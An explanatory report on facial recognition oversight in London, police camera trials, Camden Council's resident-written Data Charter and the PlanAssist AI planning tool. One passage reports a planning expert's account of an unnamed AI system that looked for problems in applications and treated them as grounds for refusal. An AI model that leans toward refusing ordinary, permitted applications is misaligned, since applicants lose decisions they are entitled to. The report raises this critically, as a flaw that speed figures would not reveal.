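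The Canadian case is the most useful comparison because it shows that a regulator can create some deterrent without a fine. The ICO's decision not to fine the King's Cross owners is much easier to defend than its saying so little in public about what the inquiry had found, which gave other landowners who might want such cameras nothing specific to learn from. When handling a request about Facewatch, the ICO itself listed the public interest in knowing why it had closed a case with "no further action" as an argument for disclosure. Yet it still withheld information in August 2025 when someone asked for its policy documents and internal position papers since January 2021 on facial recognition in shops and other commercial settings, according to its *IC-401014-G2Y5* (2025).

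The Facewatch case also makes the age of the law seem a weaker excuse. Facewatch runs a shared national watchlist, so a person reported by one shop can trigger an alert in another. The ICO (2023) investigated it under the newer law, while it was operating, and concluded that it had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. The ICO listed breaches of several rules, including those on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, data retention, biometric data and criminal offence data. Facewatch then described changes it had made or would make, and on 28 March 2023 the ICO closed the case without regulatory action, reserving the right to revisit it if new information emerged.

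If the changes were good, this outcome was more productive than a fine alone might have been, but the ICO redacted the list of changes. It also closed the case without publishing a ruling, which made it easy for Facewatch to present the outcome in its own way. Seven weeks later, the ICO sent the company an "urgent letter" about its public statements on the outcome and its use of the Commissioner's logo without consent.

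City Hall gave privately owned public spaces little extra protection. The Mayor had promised to set out rights and responsibilities in such places, and this led to the Public London Charter. Under the charter, surveillance technology should comply with codes of practice. Zack Polanski, a Green member of the London Assembly, objected in an Assembly statement that it contained no warning to private companies against biometric surveillance or storing data on the general public.

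### Police cameras in 2026

Most of the growth in facial recognition since then has been in policing. In August 2025 the ICO published new guidance for police forces, which Hunton's *UK ICO Considers Application of Data Protection Law to Live Facial Recognition* (2025) summarises. Police must show that live facial recognition is "strictly necessary", including that no less intrusive method could achieve the same purpose. This is a stricter test than the "reasonably necessary" standard for private operators.

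The Met ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras mounted on lamp posts and similar street fixtures instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the force made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Soho is in Westminster, the borough next to Camden, and the article mentions no site in Camden.

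British Transport Police did far worse in a six-month trial at London railway stations. It scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of over £320,000 and got one alert, which was false, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). No arrest resulted directly from the technology. One false alert among half a million faces is a very low error rate, much lower than the Met's at Notting Hill in 2017. But the figures don't show whether the software missed wanted people or whether none walked past. The contrast with Croydon suggests that the choice of place and watchlist matters at least as much as the software.

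The force had extended the trial to November before those results became public. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced a first Underground deployment at Victoria on 11 August 2026, after which the cameras would rotate between Underground and Network Rail stations. King's Cross has both kinds of station, but it is unclear whether the cameras have been used there or at St Pancras.

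The Met has also been testing handheld devices that let an officer scan and identify a particular person on the spot. The Mayor first confirmed this in February 2026, after repeated questions from Zoë Garbett, another Green Assembly member, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The King's Cross photographs had also come to light through an Assembly member's questions.

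Public support for facial recognition depends heavily on who uses it. In a survey for the ICO in January 2019, 82% of respondents found police use acceptable, but only 38% found use by retailers acceptable. In more recent polling, reported by Jaffer (2026) in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, a majority of Londoners raised concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance. These results do not necessarily show that opinion has changed, since a person can accept police use and still worry about mistakes.

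In June 2026, Big Brother Watch was still urging the Met to stop deployments until Parliament had legislated. By November the government held that police should use live facial recognition only to look for wanted criminals, according to *Facial Recognition Security* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. That limit would narrow the watchlist, excluding people who were merely "known offenders", one of the categories in the King's Cross agreement.

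## What does Camden's Data Charter require, and has it made a difference?

Camden Council adopted the Data Charter in January 2022 to guide its own use of residents' data. Residents wrote the principles, and the council added promises about how it would put them into practice. There is clear evidence that it kept some of those promises, but not all. Its promise to consult residents before adopting new technology now applies to PlanAssist, the planning tool that the council is helping Google DeepMind test.

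### Why the council wanted a charter

In December 2020 the council invited residents to help write a charter. Camden Council's invitation, *Have your say on how Camden uses your data* (2020), used the Camden Resident Index as its main example. The index gives each resident who registers a single record of the council services they have signed up for. Staff can use it to check an application for council housing, a school place or a disabled parking badge without searching several departments' files, and to notice sooner when someone needs help. But a list of the services people use can reveal that they are ill or short of money. The council asked residents whether the index was "a correct use of your data".

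The council's announcements about the charter in 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not cite the King's Cross cameras as a reason for it. The council's *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data* quotes Richard Olszewski, the councillor responsible for finance, on how hard it is to get the public to trust "companies and organisations, like Camden Council" with personal information. *Developing a Data Charter with Residents*, by Involve, the charity that ran the residents' sessions, also mentions health data sharing during the pandemic.

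The row may still have played a part. The first discussions with community groups were due to start around the lockdown of March 2020, so the council was planning them within seven months of the news about the cameras. But the index alone gave Camden enough reason to want residents' agreement.

### Nineteen residents and three Saturdays

The organisers had planned to start by meeting community groups in the places where they usually met. The pandemic reduced this to a few Zoom sessions, so they added 42 interviews with residents and gave the results to the Residents' Panel. The council also published case studies of its data use, including AI, and asked for comments. It got little feedback, according to *Data charter and AI technologies*, a summary by Socitm, a professional body for public sector technology staff.

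The council recruited 19 panel members to match the borough's population in the 2011 census. They met on three Saturdays in September and October 2021. Involve led the sessions, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, provided expert support. In the first half, the panel questioned specialists about the benefits and risks of using data. Camden Council lists speakers from its own staff, Transport for London, Brent Council, the consultancy Reply, the Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The list includes no one from a police force or private landowner.

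In the second half, the residents wrote a vision and seven principles, working in small groups and then all together. Involve wrote that the council "handed responsibility for drafting the Charter to residents". Leo Cassarani, the councillor who advised the cabinet on the charter, described their role more modestly, as help with "developing the foundations". Few councils would reject most of the principles, such as keeping data secure and using it for the public good. The panel particularly emphasised governance and accountability, where a council has more to lose by agreeing. The cabinet adopted the charter on 19 January 2022, after some panellists helped present it.

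### The panel that checked the council's work

In January 2023 a different group of about 20 residents spent three days reviewing how the council had applied the charter. Sam Nutt of the London Office of Technology and Innovation, which works with the capital's councils, watched one session and described it in LOTI's *How ordinary residents are creating Camden Council’s Data Charter*. The panel worked through four case studies of data projects and spotted a possible flaw in how one research project had collected its data. When they discussed monitoring air quality inside private properties, residents asked whether the council had taken new low emission zones into account. They also wanted the council to share evaluations of how well automated processes worked compared with human ones.

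Their main complaint was that the council told people too little. None of them had fully known at the start what Camden did with data. Nutt's organisation promotes this kind of engagement and he was enthusiastic about the day, so the complaint he reports is stronger evidence than the praise.

The panel added an eighth principle, on clear and accessible information, and strengthened the one about the council's partners. UKAuthority, a news site about public sector technology, had listed being clear about data use among the original seven, so the new principle seems to be partly a demand that the council do better at something it had already agreed to.

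The consultancy Icarus evaluated both panels. It recorded what participants expected, watched the sessions, gave the organisers feedback along the way and assessed the overall impact. Icarus' *Citizen's Jury evaluation* describes these methods but gives no findings. The evidence that the panels built trust comes mainly from Nutt and from participants quoted in the council's own announcements. One participant said that taking part had "strengthened my trust in Camden Council", which is encouraging, but that person had spent three days on the subject.

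### Eight principles and a list of promises

In paraphrase, the principles that Camden Council now publishes are:

1. Build trust by being transparent.
2. Provide accountability and oversight.
3. Keep data safe and secure, and handle it ethically.
4. Use data for the public good, and treat residents' data with care.
5. Focus on outcomes, so that everyone benefits.
6. Have external partners sign up to the principles.
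7. Protect people's rights and privacy.
8. Give people clear and accessible information about data use.

These are too general to settle many disputes. The council's commitments are more specific, and residents can check whether it has kept them.

| Commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of data sharing agreements | February 2022 | Unclear |
| Publication of all data protection impact assessments | June 2022 | Unclear |
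| A chief data officer | None | Unclear |
| A residents' panel every year | Yearly | One held, in January 2023, before the council changed the format |
| Accessible materials about data use | August 2023 | Partly kept |

Publishing impact assessments is probably the most valuable of these, because the law does not require organisations to make them public. The council may leave commercially confidential information out of the register, and that could include much of what residents would want to know about a deal with a technology company.

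The council has made large print and Easy Read versions of the charter. It also worked with the Turing Institute to make short animations explaining machine learning and data matching. It had promised translations and British Sign Language too, but the charter's web page lists neither as an available format.

The council said that the 2023 case studies showed how the charter had changed how it handled data, and that a new data strategy included the charter's principles. Its announcements do not name a project that it dropped or changed because of the charter.

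### From panels to Camden Talks

In July 2023 the council announced that by May 2024 it would replace the panels with less formal events called Camden Talks (Camden Council's *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023)). It planned to hold them with local charities and community groups in each of the borough's five neighbourhood areas. The council said the change responded to the second panel's recommendations, and it wanted more frequent discussions that would reach more people.

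This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about communication. A panel of 20 can't inform a whole borough, and few residents can give up three Saturdays. But Involve had described the yearly panel as an independent group of residents, experts and councillors that would also examine how the council had used data over the previous year. The council describes Camden Talks as events about changes to services and the data behind them, where residents can discuss plans and give feedback. People at an evening event are unlikely to have time to review four projects and find a flaw in one.

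The council did keep a role for panels in adopting new technology and data uses, but it has published two versions of that promise. Camden Council's *Our commitments to the Data Charter* commits it to holding a Resident Panel before deciding to implement any technology or data use that is new to the council. In the July 2023 announcement, the council promised only to "communicate with its residents", through either a panel or Camden Talks, and only if the new technology significantly changes frontline services. Under the looser version, the council could announce a decision at a public event and still keep its promise.

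### Who has to follow the charter

The charter applies to the council. It goes further than data protection law but is not itself law, so the ICO cannot punish the council for breaking it unless the council has also broken the law. The council can also change the charter's commitments.

Signing the charter is voluntary for private landowners, companies and the police. The council promised in 2022 to encourage them to sign, but neither its announcements nor its charter page names an organisation that has signed. It is unclear whether the owners of the King's Cross estate, the Met or Google ever did.

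The charter would probably have made little difference to the estate's cameras even if it had existed in 2016. The police sent photographs directly to the estate, so a register of the council's own data sharing would not have included them.

### PlanAssist

PlanAssist is a better test, because the council chose to take part. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought the tool on behalf of the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). Camden did not choose the supplier or sign the contract. Five companies bid, and each had to build a working prototype in two unpaid weeks. DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), the official award notice, records that Google Cloud won on 5 February 2026, with DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty as its associates. The contract is worth £6.9 million, or £8.3 million with VAT, and is due to run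 until May 2028.

The tool is for householder applications, such as loft conversions and extensions. It sorts and summarises incoming applications and finds the planning policies and site constraints that apply. It also checks for missing documents, looks for constraints such as protected trees, and summarises past decisions and public comments (Blake, 2026, *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*). According to Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, it then drafts an assessment and recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. The officer can change or overrule the recommendation.

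MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the tool's work as administrative and says that officers will continue to balance competing considerations themselves. The award notice goes further. It lists "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning" among the processes the tool should help with, and sets a long-term goal of near-instant decisions in straightforward cases. Both documents leave the final decision to officers. But an officer who starts from a finished draft with a recommendation is doing a different job from one who starts with the plans, and the faster the process is meant to be, the less time the officer has to disagree with the draft.

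Camden, Barnet and Dorset volunteered for trials, which began in May 2026. MHCLG planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to add nine more councils for a year. By the end of October the plan was to add 12, including Westminster and Lambeth, and the government intended to offer the tool to every council in England by the end of 2027.

### What the 58% means

*Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a DeepMind blog post (Larter and Thacker, 2026), reported that PlanAssist had cut assessment times for householder applications by "up to 58%". The government said the tool had cut officers' time on key tasks by 58%, according to *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications*, a Camden New Journal report (Osley, 2026). "Up to" normally means the best result, not the average, and "key tasks" may leave out part of the job. It is unclear how many applications the testers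 timed, which tasks they counted and what they compared the tool with.

The comparison matters because Camden and Barnet had already tried newer planning software without PlanAssist. MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reported that pilots in four councils, including those two, had cut the time taken to validate and assess householder applications by 40%. If the testers measured the 58% against the older process, PlanAssist's advantage over the newer software is much smaller than 58%.

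In Lambeth, the 40% came to 35 minutes per application, which implies that these steps had taken about an hour and a half. A 58% cut would then save roughly 50 minutes. This is useful to a busy department, but for most of the eight weeks that a household typically waits, no officer is working on its application. The government wants to halve the wait to four weeks, but the award notice excludes the 21-day public consultation, site visits and committee dates from its targets because software cannot be expected to shorten them.

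Time saved also does not show whether the recommendations are good. The obvious check is to run the tool on applications that officers have already decided, count how often it agrees with them, and examine the disagreements. Neither Osley nor Blake reports results from such a check.

### A different tool that looked for reasons to refuse

Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, gave an example in October 2026 of what such a check might find. He told a London Assembly committee that he had advised a company, which he did not name, that was bidding for the government contract. Its system had processed three or four applications, using data that he thought came from Islington and Camden. According to Osley, Kiely said the system's "personality" was to look for a problem and then treat it as grounds for refusal. When he raised this, the company told him the system would learn.

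Kiely did not suggest that he was describing PlanAssist, and a few applications cannot establish a pattern even in the system he saw. He also does not oppose AI in planning. In the UK government's June press release about the trials, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, he welcomed the announcement and called Extract, a separate tool that digitises old planning records, "game changing".

His example still matters for PlanAssist because measuring speed would not reveal the fault it describes. Almost every extension affects a neighbour's light or view to some degree, and much of a planner's skill is in deciding whether the effect is serious enough to justify refusal. A tool that is good at finding conflicts with policy but poor at weighing them could save an officer time on every application and still lead to worse decisions.

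The committee also heard that residents were using AI to write long objections, some with invented content. Kiely warned them that planners would put these through an AI system to get "ten bullet points". Lauren Andres, a professor of planning at University College London, worried that AI could favour people with the skills to influence it. The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) said in late November that the committee would continue its investigation.

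### Has Camden consulted its residents?

Camden does not appear to have published an impact assessment for PlanAssist or held a panel or public event about it. That doesn't necessarily break its commitments. In reply to a freedom of information request in October 2026, the council said its officers had not used the tool on any live Camden application. It had given the project team about 100 recently decided householder applications to help develop the tool. The council expects to use PlanAssist on live applications in a later phase, but has set no date.

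The stricter version of the council's promise requires a panel before the council decides to implement a new technology, and the council can fairly argue that helping to test a prototype is not implementing it. The law may not require an impact assessment at this stage either, since much of a planning application is already on a public register. But the promise also covers new uses of data, and giving 100 residents' applications to a team that includes Google is arguably a new use. The principles on transparency and clear information already apply too. MHCLG and Google DeepMind (2026) announced in June that Camden was taking part, but details of what the council had handed over came out through the information request.

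The council will find the promise harder to avoid once it sets a date for live use. Even the looser version should apply, because software that recommends whether a neighbour's extension should go ahead is new to the council's planners, and a tool meant to halve waiting times would significantly change a frontline service. A panel could ask for the comparison of automated and human work that residents requested in 2023. The council would need to use new cases for it, because the team has already used the first 100 to develop the tool.
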